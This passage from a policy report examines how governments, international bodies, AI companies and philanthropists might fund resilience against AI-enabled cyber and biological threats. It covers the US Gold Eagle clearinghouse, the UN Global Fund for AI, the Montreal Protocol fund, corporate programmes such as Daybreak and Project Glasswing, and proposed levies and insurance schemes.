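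Italy's billion is the largest sum in the table, but it is the hardest to count as resilience funding because, as the Paris Peace Forum points out, it reaches companies as venture capital. Investors choose a security firm because it may make money, and their investment does not make a rural hospital safer if the hospital cannot afford the firm's product.

American policy is the most ambitious on paper. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The order provides no new money. It directs the budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws, and all its measures depend on what Congress appropriates.

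The order also created the clearinghouse that the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle, using the government's existing authorities and resources. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Gold Eagle is meant to help because AI now finds flaws faster than people can sort through the reports. Researchers and companies send their reports to a system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software discards duplicates and ranks the rest, and analysts take the most dangerous flaws to the developers responsible for fixing them. The government then tells the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks which fixes matter most. All of this is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot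 order a company to make one.

Security specialists had serious doubts a month after the launch, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, warned that the Carnegie Mellon team lacks the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait weeks or months, while attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. She also called a central store of unrepaired flaws a "juicy target" for hackers. Alex Stamos, another security executive, would rather see the government rebuild CISA, which already had the job of warning operators before the administration cut the agency back.

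### How one country's spending protects others

The White House presents Gold Eagle as a way to protect Americans and secure US dominance in AI. But if it works, people in other countries will get much of the benefit. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that providers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use, are taking part. When they publish a fix, a hospital in Kenya or a bank in China can install it. The United States could hardly prevent this without also denying the fix to many of its own users.

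However, users in other countries benefit from a security patch only if they install it promptly. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so publishing a patch briefly raises the risk for anyone who hasn't installed it. A country with few technicians gains least from the patches that richer countries publish, and may even become less secure.

Warnings and research cross borders easily. The Paris Peace Forum finds that most members of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, do not fund their own research on AI safety and security. They base their policies on evidence that others produce, mainly with British and American money. These governments are free riding, but the research is no less useful to the countries that paid for it. But if those countries stop paying, nobody else is ready to take over. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its research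 fund collapsed too, and the safety projects to which it had committed about $30 million suddenly lost their support.

Vaccination and computer security protect foreigners by reducing the harm that spreads from one country to others. If enough people are immune, each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average, so an outbreak dies out and fewer travellers carry it abroad. Criminals assemble hijacked computers into networks and use them to attack targets in other countries. When a government gets these machines cleaned up for their owners' sake, criminals also lose the use of them for attacks abroad.

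The CrowdStrike failure gives a rough sense of how much such spillovers could be worth. American firms bore a little over $5 billion of the $13 billion in losses. If the United States had foreseen the failure and considered only those firms' losses, it would have paid up to about $5 billion to prevent it, and the rest of the world would have avoided about $8 billion in losses without paying anything. If prevention had cost $8 billion, the United States would have refused, even though the world as a whole stood to lose $13 billion.

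Some spillovers are harmful. A criminal who finds American hospitals too well defended may turn to hospitals elsewhere. National spending then moves part of the damage to countries that spend less, so total damage falls by less than the damage recorded in the spending country.

### What states keep to themselves

Published fixes protect everyone, but governments do not publish every flaw they find. An intelligence agency can use an unknown flaw to read a rival's messages, and loses that access once the software's maker fixes it.

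Suppose an agency finds a flaw worth $30 million to it for spying. If criminals found it too, they would do $100 million of damage at home and $400 million abroad. With a 20% chance that they will find it, the expected damage at home is $20 million, so a government that counts only harm to its own citizens would keep the flaw secret. The expected damage worldwide is $100 million. If the foreign victims are mostly in a rival country, the government may not count their losses at all.

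AI could weaken this incentive. As more people search the same software with similar tools, somebody else becomes more likely to find a secret flaw. If that chance rises to 50% in the example, the expected damage at home is $50 million and the government does better to publish. But AI also helps the agency find more flaws, so it can publish most of them and still keep the few that rivals are least likely to discover.

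In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England by exploiting a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals-intelligence agency, had kept for its own use. Hackers had obtained and leaked the NSA's tools. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

The June order also gave the NSA a role in setting up the new American clearinghouse, although the agency has an interest in leaving some flaws unfixed. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the project's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Foreign researchers have even more reason for caution. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, writes that in December 2026 the NSA would not say whether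 it had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as had been reported. Such a request could protect American secrets, preserve access to other countries' secrets, or both.

Governments also withhold what they learn about AI models. Under the June order, the NSA runs classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and shares the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The secrecy is defensible because criminals could use a public ranking to choose a model. But it also leaves other governments guessing what cyberattacks their hospitals and power companies may soon face.

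Early access to the models is another advantage states can keep. The order invites developers to give the American government a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to choose those partners with officials. Defenders with early access can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Even a close ally may have to wait. When Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, its flaw-finding model, the German government at first had no access, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. More money for the BSI would not have solved that problem, because an American company made the decision.

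### What states will not buy for others

Spillovers reach other countries only when their needs resemble those of the country that pays. For example, one respondent to the Paris Peace Forum's consultation observed that the tests rich countries develop for AI models mostly reflect English-speaking and rich-country settings, and so underestimate the risks elsewhere. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in English might still write one in Hausa, and a British or American institute has little reason of its own to check.

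National spending on equipment and staff helps other countries even less. The American order promises help to rural hospitals in the United States, but a rural hospital in Malawi gets only the published fixes, which it may have no technician to install. Jackson argues that states outside the AI race can afford resilience more easily because they have no development costs to recover. That may be true of Germany, but a country that struggles to pay its nurses has little to spend on resilience even without those costs. In his worst scenario, countries that use little AI suffer most because they bear the damage from other people's systems without any benefits to offset it.

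The competitive argument also gives a state a reason not to help its rivals become resilient, since it is paying for resilience in order to outlast them. In Jackson's illustration, the latecomer catches up only because its costs are 5% lower than the leader's. If it shared its methods and the leader's costs fell by the same amount, the latecomer would never catch up in Scenario 2.

Defenders of national funding can reply that a large state has selfish reasons to protect some foreigners. It depends on factories, ports and software companies abroad, and an attack on one of them can halt production at home. Protecting a supplier may then cost less than the disruption. A larger economy has more of these connections, so a great power may gain enough to pay the full cost itself, as in Olson's privileged group. A state also has reason to protect its allies, because an intruder in one ally's network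 may find a way into the others. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) cites an official who says that NATO's spending on cyberdefence has risen tenfold.

This reply justifies much foreign spending, but only in countries that are useful to the payer. A chip factory in Taiwan would qualify long before a clinic in Malawi. Even a useful supplier cannot count on help, because the large state may decide to bring production home instead. And when the supplier is also a rival, as China is for many American companies, the state must weigh keeping the supplier's factories running against the risk of strengthening a rival.

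## The case for a pooled international fund

National funding protects foreigners either by accident or because they are useful to the country that pays. A pooled fund would collect money from many states and spend it wherever protection is weakest. A clinic in Malawi could get help because its computers are easy to attack, whether or not any donor trades with Malawi.

A pooled fund could solve the problem facing the five rich states that need to give five poor ones $40 in total. If all five share the cost, each gains $8, but each would gain $16 by leaving the bill to the others. Suppose they agree that the fund will hold their contributions and spend nothing until all five have paid. A state that refuses to pay then gains nothing, because the poor states stay unprotected and the minimum doesn't rise. Each state still gains $8 if everyone pays, so all five pay.

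The condition works only if the other states would hold to it. If one state refuses, the remaining four would still gain $6 each by going ahead without it, and the refusing state knows this. The condition therefore has to bind the donors in advance, which is a reason to write it into a treaty or the fund's founding rules.

Separate donors also tend to choose the same recipients. When protection depends on the weakest country, helping four popular countries out of five may achieve nothing, and a fund responsible for all five can pay for the last one. Governments may also trust a pooled fund more than a single donor. A government might hesitate to let American or Chinese engineers look for flaws in its power grid, since either country's intelligence agencies could use what they found. Engineers who answer to a fund with many contributors would raise less suspicion. A fund with enough contributors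 can also survive losing one, unlike the AI safety projects that depended on FTX.

### The UN's Global Fund for AI

The closest thing to a pooled fund for AI resilience is a United Nations proposal with a different purpose. In September 2024, an expert body convened by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global fund for AI in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The experts wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country a minimum ability to use and adapt AI, and they found no existing fund with the scale and mandate to do it. The same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Guterres for ways to pay for this through voluntary contributions only, particularly from companies and philanthropists.

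Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), also known by its document number, A/79/966. It proposes three mechanisms:

1. A Global Fund for AI would pool voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies and make grants, first to the countries with the least AI capacity.
2. A coordination platform would help funders avoid duplicating each other's work, while each kept control of its own money.
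3. A matching service would connect countries with offers of in-kind help, such as computing time, training and data.

The fund's first recipients would be countries with unreliable power and internet connections, few specialists and almost no computing capacity, where private investors see little chance of a return. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would raise a group of them one level on a five-level scale of AI capacity within two to four years. Independent experts would assess the proposals, and donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the steering committee. The fund could close once it had met its goals.

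Guterres argued that existing promises would leave gaps. African leaders had resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but several such announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

In February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, the top of the earlier range (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also about 0.5% of global corporate investment in AI in 2025, by Stanford's figures. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

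It is unclear whether those recommendations have appeared, and the fund has not yet been set up. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described it as something Guterres "has proposed" when he spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, and no government or company is publicly known to have pledged money to it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit ended with a general appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's original request, lists a single milestone, the submission of the 2025 report, and marks it complete. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the $3 billion.

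In-kind help has progressed further than cash. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity. This may have been easier to agree to because a government that offers a training centre spends the money at home and decides what to teach.

Guterres wants the Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Some of this would help with defence, since a country needs trained people to secure its networks. But the plan includes no respirators, backup generators or technicians to install patches, so even a fully funded version would not be a resilience fund. A country that adopts more AI without better defences also gives attackers more targets.

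Resilience would need either its own fund or a wider mandate for the one Guterres described in Barbados. He presented that fund as a way to narrow the gap in countries' ability to manage AI risks, so a wider mandate is conceivable. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in a consultation that drew over 1,500 written submissions before the UN's July dialogue on AI. Most other groups put safety first. A fund that paid for both could give poor countries the computing power they ask for and rich ones some protection in return. But resilience could lose out when each year's budget is negotiated, so a wider mandate would need to reserve a fixed share for it.

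### What nine other funds suggest

Whoever designs a resilience fund can learn from existing ones. In *Financing the AI Triad*, a University of Oxford white paper, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) looked for lessons for funding AI in poorer countries. They reviewed funding in health, climate, infrastructure and technology to find features that recur in successful schemes. They then checked those features against nine funds, including Gavi (which buys vaccines for poor countries), the Green Climate Fund, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They chose funds with different purposes and structures because they reasoned that a feature found in many kinds of successful fund is more likely to be useful in a new one.

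They arrived at five principles.

| Principle | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Governance | Independent reviewers judge proposals, and no contributor has more than 20% of the votes |
| Predictable finance | Donors pledge new money every three to five years, and the fund keeps reserves for 12 months of spending |
| Measuring results | A few clear indicators, which the fund can revise as it learns |
| Local ownership | Each country prepares its own investment plan, and outside money adds to its spending instead of replacing it |
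| Integrity | Real-time financial reports, random audits, protection for whistleblowers and rules on conflicts of interest |

The first two principles respond to the failures that Velasco and colleagues found: capture by narrow interests, and unstable income when a fund relies on a few donors. A cap on votes addresses capture but doesn't stabilize income. A donor with 20% of the votes may still supply half the money, and the fund will be careful not to offend that donor.

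Under the reserve rule, a fund that planned to spend $3 billion a year would need another $3 billion in the bank, so donors would have to pay in $6 billion before the end of the first year or let the fund start slowly. Longer replenishment periods also risk tying the fund to outdated spending plans. At the pace of early 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided would grow about two hundredfold over three years. A resilience fund would therefore need both stable income and the freedom to change what it buys.

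Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can prove little. They drew selectively on the nine cases, call the principles hypotheses that need testing, and found no published research on which ways of funding AI capacity work in poor countries. They also suggest that a fund's design may matter more than its size, but treat that as unproven. None of the nine funds requires states to contribute, so comparing them cannot show whether compulsory contributions work better than voluntary ones.

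### The fund that helped save the ozone layer

The best precedent for compulsory contributions is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make far more refrigerators, and CFCs were the cheap way to make them. If they had gone ahead with CFCs, they could have offset much of other countries' cuts.

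In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create a fund for developing countries. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if other countries, chiefly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Industrialised members owe contributions based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget. Developing countries pay nothing. Seven members from each group run the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a simple majority within each group, so donors can block a project together but not individually.

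The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty compared with what a country would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory is about to replace a machine for $500,000. A machine that works without CFCs costs $700,000, retraining the staff costs $50,000, and the substitute chemical adds $30,000 during the period that the fund covers. The new machine also saves $20,000 of electricity. The incremental cost is:

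$700,000 + $50,000 + $30,000 – $20,000 – $500,000 = $260,000

The factory gets $260,000, so complying leaves it no worse off. Donors do not pay for the machine it would have bought anyway. The costs are "agreed" in that the fund lists which ones are eligible and its committee can reject inflated claims.

Donors agreed to contribute between $400 million and $500 million in new money for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023. They raised this to $965 million for 2024–2026, after the treaty's members had also decided to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Some former Soviet states paid little or nothing in the 1990s, but most of the money arrived.

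Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The fund is only partly responsible, since the treaty also bans trade in these chemicals with non-members and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. But China and India had little reason to join without the money.

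AI resilience lacks several of the conditions that made the CFC phase-out possible. Each country reports how many tonnes of CFCs it makes and uses, so everyone can see who is complying and when the work is finished. Nobody has an equivalent measure of resilience, as Gandhi and colleagues found in Australia. A factory also has to be converted only once, whereas a hospital has to keep installing patches and replacing expired respirators for as long as the threat lasts.

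Incremental cost is also harder to define. A hospital that secures its computers mainly protects itself and would have bought some security anyway. To pay only for the additional security, the fund would have to guess how much the hospital would have bought without help, and the recipient's government has an incentive to claim that the hospital would have bought none.

The ozone fund is also part of a treaty under which developing countries receive money to meet deadlines they have accepted, and countries that stay outside lose trade. No treaty requires a country to patch its hospitals' software, and refusing to trade with countries that don't would penalize the poorest for their poverty. Finally, spies can exploit a rival's unpatched computers, but no state gained a military advantage from a rival's old refrigerators.

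DNA screening comes closest to meeting these conditions. The number of suppliers is limited, and a rule such as the American one specifies what an inspector should check. That rule also gives foreign firms that want American customers a reason to screen, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban gave countries a reason to join. A fund could pay suppliers in poorer countries the extra cost of screening software and staff. It would probably need only a small part of $3 billion.

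### Pledges, assessed shares and levies

States can fund a common purpose through voluntary pledges, through assessed contributions set by a formula, or through a levy on some activity.

Voluntary pledges are the quickest to arrange because they need no treaty, and they can raise a lot of money. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. But each donor decides how much to give, so any donor can free ride, and a new government can cancel its predecessor's pledge. The Green Climate Fund, which is also voluntary, has had trouble collecting what donors pledged.

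Donors can make their pledges firmer by signing contracts. The United Nations cites the example of the bonds that support Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Governments sign legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank uses them to sell bonds to investors, and Gavi gets the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The method would suit one-off resilience purchases such as network upgrades and generators, which do more good the earlier they arrive. It would suit technicians' salaries less well, because donors would still be repaying bondholders long after the fund had spent the money.

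Assessed contributions remove the annual argument over who should give how much. They also make shortfalls visible, since everyone knows what each state owes, but they do not force states to pay. A UN member two full years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but nobody can seize the money, and the United States has repeatedly paid late or withheld part of its share. States would also have to agree to be assessed. The General Assembly can divide the UN's own expenses among its members, but a large fund for hospitals and power grids would realistically need a separate agreement, which any state could decline to join.

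Levies avoid the yearly budget fight because the money comes in automatically. The best-known example is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. France introduced it in 2006, and several other countries followed. Passengers must pay it where it applies, but each state decides whether to impose it, and most never have. The charge had raised just over $2.5 billion by 2025, or roughly $130 million a year. At that rate, collecting $3 billion would take about 23 years.

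Guterres used the ticket charge as a model for a contribution of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of technology transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate. At the lower rate it would require $30 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's annual economic output. In the UN's version, the contribution is a donation from a consortium of technology companies. A company could leave if it found paying inconvenient, so the contributions would be no more reliable than a pledge. A compulsory levy on AI companies would be more dependable, but governments would have to impose it.

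### Dividing $3 billion a year

The UN scale of assessments shows what a compulsory fund would cost each state. The scale starts from each country's share of world income and reduces it for those with heavy debts or low income per person. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the budget, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each.

Suppose states used the 2025–2027 scale to raise $3 billion a year for resilience. This would be far more than the UN's plan, which calls for $3 billion in total, and about nine times the current annual budget of the ozone fund. It would equal about four-fifths of the UN's regular budget for 2025, so every state's regular UN bill would rise by about that proportion. The table, in millions of dollars, also shows what states would pay if the largest payer, or the two largest, did not contribute and the others made up the difference.

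| State | Share of scale | All pay | United States abstains | United States and China abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 660 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 20.004% | 600 | 769 | 0 |
| Japan | 6.930% | 208 | 267 | 358 |
| Germany | 5.692% | 171 | 219 | 294 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 120 | 154 | 206 |
| France | 3.858% | 116 | 148 | 200 |
| All others | 37.525% | 1,126 | 1,443 | 1,941 |

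These sums are small for a rich country. The American share is less than a tenth of the roughly $8 billion that the CrowdStrike failure cost firms outside the United States. A state that pays the minimum would owe $30,000 a year, and the least developed countries would each owe at most $300,000.

If the United States abstains, the fund will be $660 million short. It can either shrink to $2.34 billion or ask the other states to pay 28% more. If they pay more, China would owe an extra $169 million a year to cover for its main rival. Its share of contributions would rise to nearly 26%, while the Oxford rule would hold its share of votes at 20%. China would have good reason to refuse. If it left too, the gap would grow to $1.26 billion, and the remaining states would each have to pay 72% more than their original share.

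If an AI resilience fund copied the ozone fund's rule that developing countries pay nothing, China could draw on it instead of contributing $600 million, because China counts as a developing country under the ozone treaty. American legislators would be unlikely to vote for that.

American participation is doubtful. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A fund that buys generators does not govern anyone's AI, so this objection need not apply to it. But Washington would accept the fund more easily if it stood outside the UN, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. China may prefer a fund inside the UN. *Advancing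 a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the UN.

The founding agreement could deal with abstention by setting a threshold, so that no state pays until states with a certain share of the scale have joined. All the states other than the United States and China add up to 58%, so a 60% threshold would require at least one of those two to join, but neither could block the fund alone. An 80% threshold would require both. Each would then know that refusing meant there would be no fund, and that knowledge made the five rich states pay in the earlier example. But each could also use its veto to demand control over where the money went, and if either thought the other needed the fund more, their bargaining would delay help for the hospitals.

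## The case for funding by AI companies and philanthropy

AI companies and philanthropists can start spending at once, without waiting for governments to agree on a pooled fund. The companies arguably ought to pay anyway, because they build the technology that creates the risk.

A developer earns money by releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws, but if criminals use the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear the damage. Economists since Arthur Pigou in 1920 have argued for charging whoever causes such damage. A company that had to pay would test its models for longer, or release them to fewer people, whenever that cost less than the harm it prevented. It would pass some of the charge on to its customers, which is arguably fair because people who gain from AI would then pay for protection against it. When governments pay, part of the bill falls on countries that hardly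 use AI.

The companies also have things that no finance ministry can supply, such as the models themselves and early knowledge of what the next ones can do. They can move quickly, too. The ozone treaty's members took three years to agree on a fund, while OpenAI wants defenders to use up its $1 billion Daybreak programme within six months. A company with customers in many countries also has less reason than a government to care whether one state gains more than another. This last advantage is limited, since OpenAI does not offer its services in China.

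### What the companies have promised and paid

The largest promise comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. The foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and a stake worth about $167 billion at the end, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025.

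Giving has since grown. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion within a year, partly as a first step towards the $25 billion for resilience and disease research. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $25 billion has no deadline; Zaremba writes only that the foundation expects to invest it "in the years ahead".

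How much goes to resilience is less clear. In mid-2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, or about 0.5% of the $25 billion, but that programme also covers model safety and AI's effects on young people. The foundation's funding for disease research has been public for longer. It announced $100 million in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in additional funding for open scientific datasets. At the start of October, Zaremba's essay was still the latest resilience news on the OpenAI Foundation's home page.

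Some details of one resilience grant are public. The foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The grant is meant to cut the time from sample to usable result from 14 days to three. If infections doubled every three days, a warning 11 days earlier would arrive when there were about a thirteenth as many cases. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would take much more money, and it hopes the project will show governments and other donors what a full system would cost.

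The company, not the foundation, is funding Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, and little of the funding may be cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's products. OpenAI also counts training, technical support and partnerships toward the total, but gives no breakdown. Credit costs the giver less than its face value. If running the models costs OpenAI 40 cents for each dollar it charges, $1 billion of credit would cost it $400 million, and any unused credit would cost it nothing.

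OpenAI's programme serves American organisations first, with priority for water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and the maintainers of open-source software. They can use the models to search old code for flaws and to write and test repairs. When it announced the programme in September 2026, OpenAI intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

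Anthropic's nearest equivalent is Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026 with up to $100 million in credit for using Mythos and $4 million in cash for open-source security groups. Cyber Daily reports that OpenAI followed with Daybreak, so competition between companies may encourage this kind of giving.

Google and Microsoft made larger promises in 2021, before the current wave of AI. Google told the White House it would spend $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years, and Microsoft said it would spend $20 billion. Much of this was for making their own products safer, which they already had commercial reasons to do. Microsoft also offered American governments $150 million in technical services, and in 2024 it gave small rural hospitals in the United States discounts of up to 75% on its security products.

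The four companies jointly fund research through the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with just over $10 million from them and several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a grant to the California Institute of Technology for AI that detects proteins designed to mimic biological threats.

### Who got Mythos first

Mythos's ability to find software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic had to decide who could use the model first. It chose about a dozen large companies and industry bodies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

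This was a reasonable choice for a best-shot good. A repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, and the organisations that maintain those programs can make it. A rural hospital with the same access would mostly have found flaws in software it could not change.

The list also favoured large American companies, several of them investors in Anthropic. Anthropic may have picked them purely on merit, but it did not need anyone else's consent. According to the Paris Peace Forum, most governments depend on developers' goodwill even to understand the threat. The Forum cites a July 2026 plan in which the European Commission observes that each company grants access through its own process and that European organisations can see little of how those processes work. The Commission wants a common blueprint for access, with contingency measures in case a company withdraws a model.

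Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose quickly, and that a model open to every defender is also open to attackers. Those are good reasons for a short list but weaker reasons for letting the company write it alone, since a public body could set the criteria in advance and the company could apply them.

### Philanthropists outside the companies

Foundations not backed by AI companies could avoid some of these problems. The Paris Peace Forum has mapped the main such foundations that fund AI safety or cybersecurity.

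| Funder | Disclosed amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (US) | $330 million by 2023 | Risks from AI |
| Longview Philanthropy (UK) | Over $204 million by June 2026 | Risks from AI |
| Hewlett Foundation (US) | $160 million, 2014–2023 | Cybersecurity |
| Hewlett Foundation (US) | $100 million, 2026–2031 | Technology and security, with critical infrastructure first |
| Schmidt Sciences (US) | $125 million over five years | AI that benefits society |
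| Craig Newmark Philanthropies (US) | $100 million, pledged in 2022 | Civil cyber defence, mainly American |

The amounts cover different periods and include both pledges and completed grants, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total. Several other funders disclose no figure. Work that combines AI and cybersecurity gets little funding, because the groups of donors concerned about AI and about hacking developed separately. Hewlett's new programme is the main exception.

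Foundations in continental Europe and Japan mostly pay for policy work, and the Forum found none that funds technical research on AI safety or security at scale.

The map also shows how much depends on a few donors. FTX's research fund collapsed after nine months. Hewlett, then one of the few large donors in cybersecurity, closed its programme in 2023 as planned and did not announce the new one until three years later.

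Philanthropy is also slower than its defenders suggest. One American funder told the Forum that the first payment comes about five months after a call for proposals at best, and later for organisations outside the United States. That is much less time than a treaty takes, but slightly longer than the 4.7-month doubling time for AI's cyber tasks.

Most of the money on the map goes to research, but some donors also fund physical protections. Coefficient Giving has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling protective equipment for critical infrastructure workers, and it seeks projects on air disinfection. A donor can pay to show that such equipment works, but buying enough for every essential worker would probably take a government's budget.

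### Three ways to make payment compulsory

Pigou's argument does not support voluntary gifts. A company that gives $1 billion to water utilities has no more reason to test its next model carefully, because the size of the gift does not depend on the harm the model does. Companies can also free ride on each other, since every developer benefits if a competitor pays to calm public fears about AI. A compulsory charge could fix the free riding, and if it rose with the risk, it could also make companies more careful.

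Governments could impose a levy on AI companies' revenue or on the computing power they use. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so a 1% levy would raise about $500 million a year from that company. A revenue levy would miss developers that give their models away. A levy on computing power would reach them, and would begin during training, before a model earns anything. But computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a small model built for biology may be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

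The tax rates could be low, since $3 billion is about 0.5% of a year's corporate investment in AI. But a state that taxes its own AI companies gives foreign ones a small advantage, and companies can move data centres to places without the tax.

Oil importers already pay an international levy of this kind. It finances a fund that compensates victims of tanker spills, and any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year has to contribute. Because the levy is based on where the oil arrives, it is hard for a company to escape by moving its headquarters. But neither the United States nor mainland China belongs to the fund. The United States has its own fund, financed by a tax on each barrel.

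In 2020, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a **windfall clause**, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must pay if their profits pass a threshold. The threshold is a share of the world's economic output, which is now roughly $120 trillion a year. For example, a company might owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profits above that.

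| Annual profit | Payment |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion |

A company might sign the clause because it costs nothing today and pleases the public. But this also means the clause raises no money now, so it does little for resilience. Payments would begin at $120 billion in profit, more than twice OpenAI's revenue, and hospitals need their defences before AI companies become that rich. A company that earned 2% of world output might also be powerful enough to avoid paying. The clause suits its original purpose of sharing the benefits of AI widely.

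**Mandatory insurance.** Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments insure AI developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers, and charge them fees that reflect the risk. If experts put a company's yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage at one in a thousand, its annual fee would be about $100 million. Halving the risk would save the company $50 million a year. Of the three charges, this one follows Pigou most closely.

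Trout would spend the fees on safety research, and let developers influence the choice of projects through a matching formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl devised in 2018. If *n* contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the fees cover the difference between F and what the contributors gave. The formula rewards projects that many contributors support.

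| Contributions | Total given | Project receives | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company gives $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Four companies give $1 million each | $4 million | $16 million | $12 million |
| 100 clinics give $100 each | $10,000 | $1 million | $990,000 |

The formula meets Samuelson's condition for a public good. When four companies give equally, an extra dollar from any one of them raises the project's funding by $4. Each therefore keeps giving until its own gain from a dollar of research falls to $0.25, when the four gains add up to the dollar's cost. Without the match, each company would stop when its own gain fell to $1.

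This works only if contributors act separately. A company that split its $4 million among four subsidiaries would turn $4 million of research into $16 million, so the government would have to check who was behind each gift. The fund would also need to limit its matching, because the fees may not cover every match. Money spent on research is not available to pay claims, so taxpayers would still bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.

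Trout's scheme pays for research on AI safety, but a government could extend it to resilience. Hospitals with better defences suffer less when a model helps an attacker, so protecting them should lower the expected damage and therefore the developers' fees. If clinics and water companies could also contribute, as in the table's last row, small sums from many of them would direct a large amount of money to what they need.

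### Conflicts of interest

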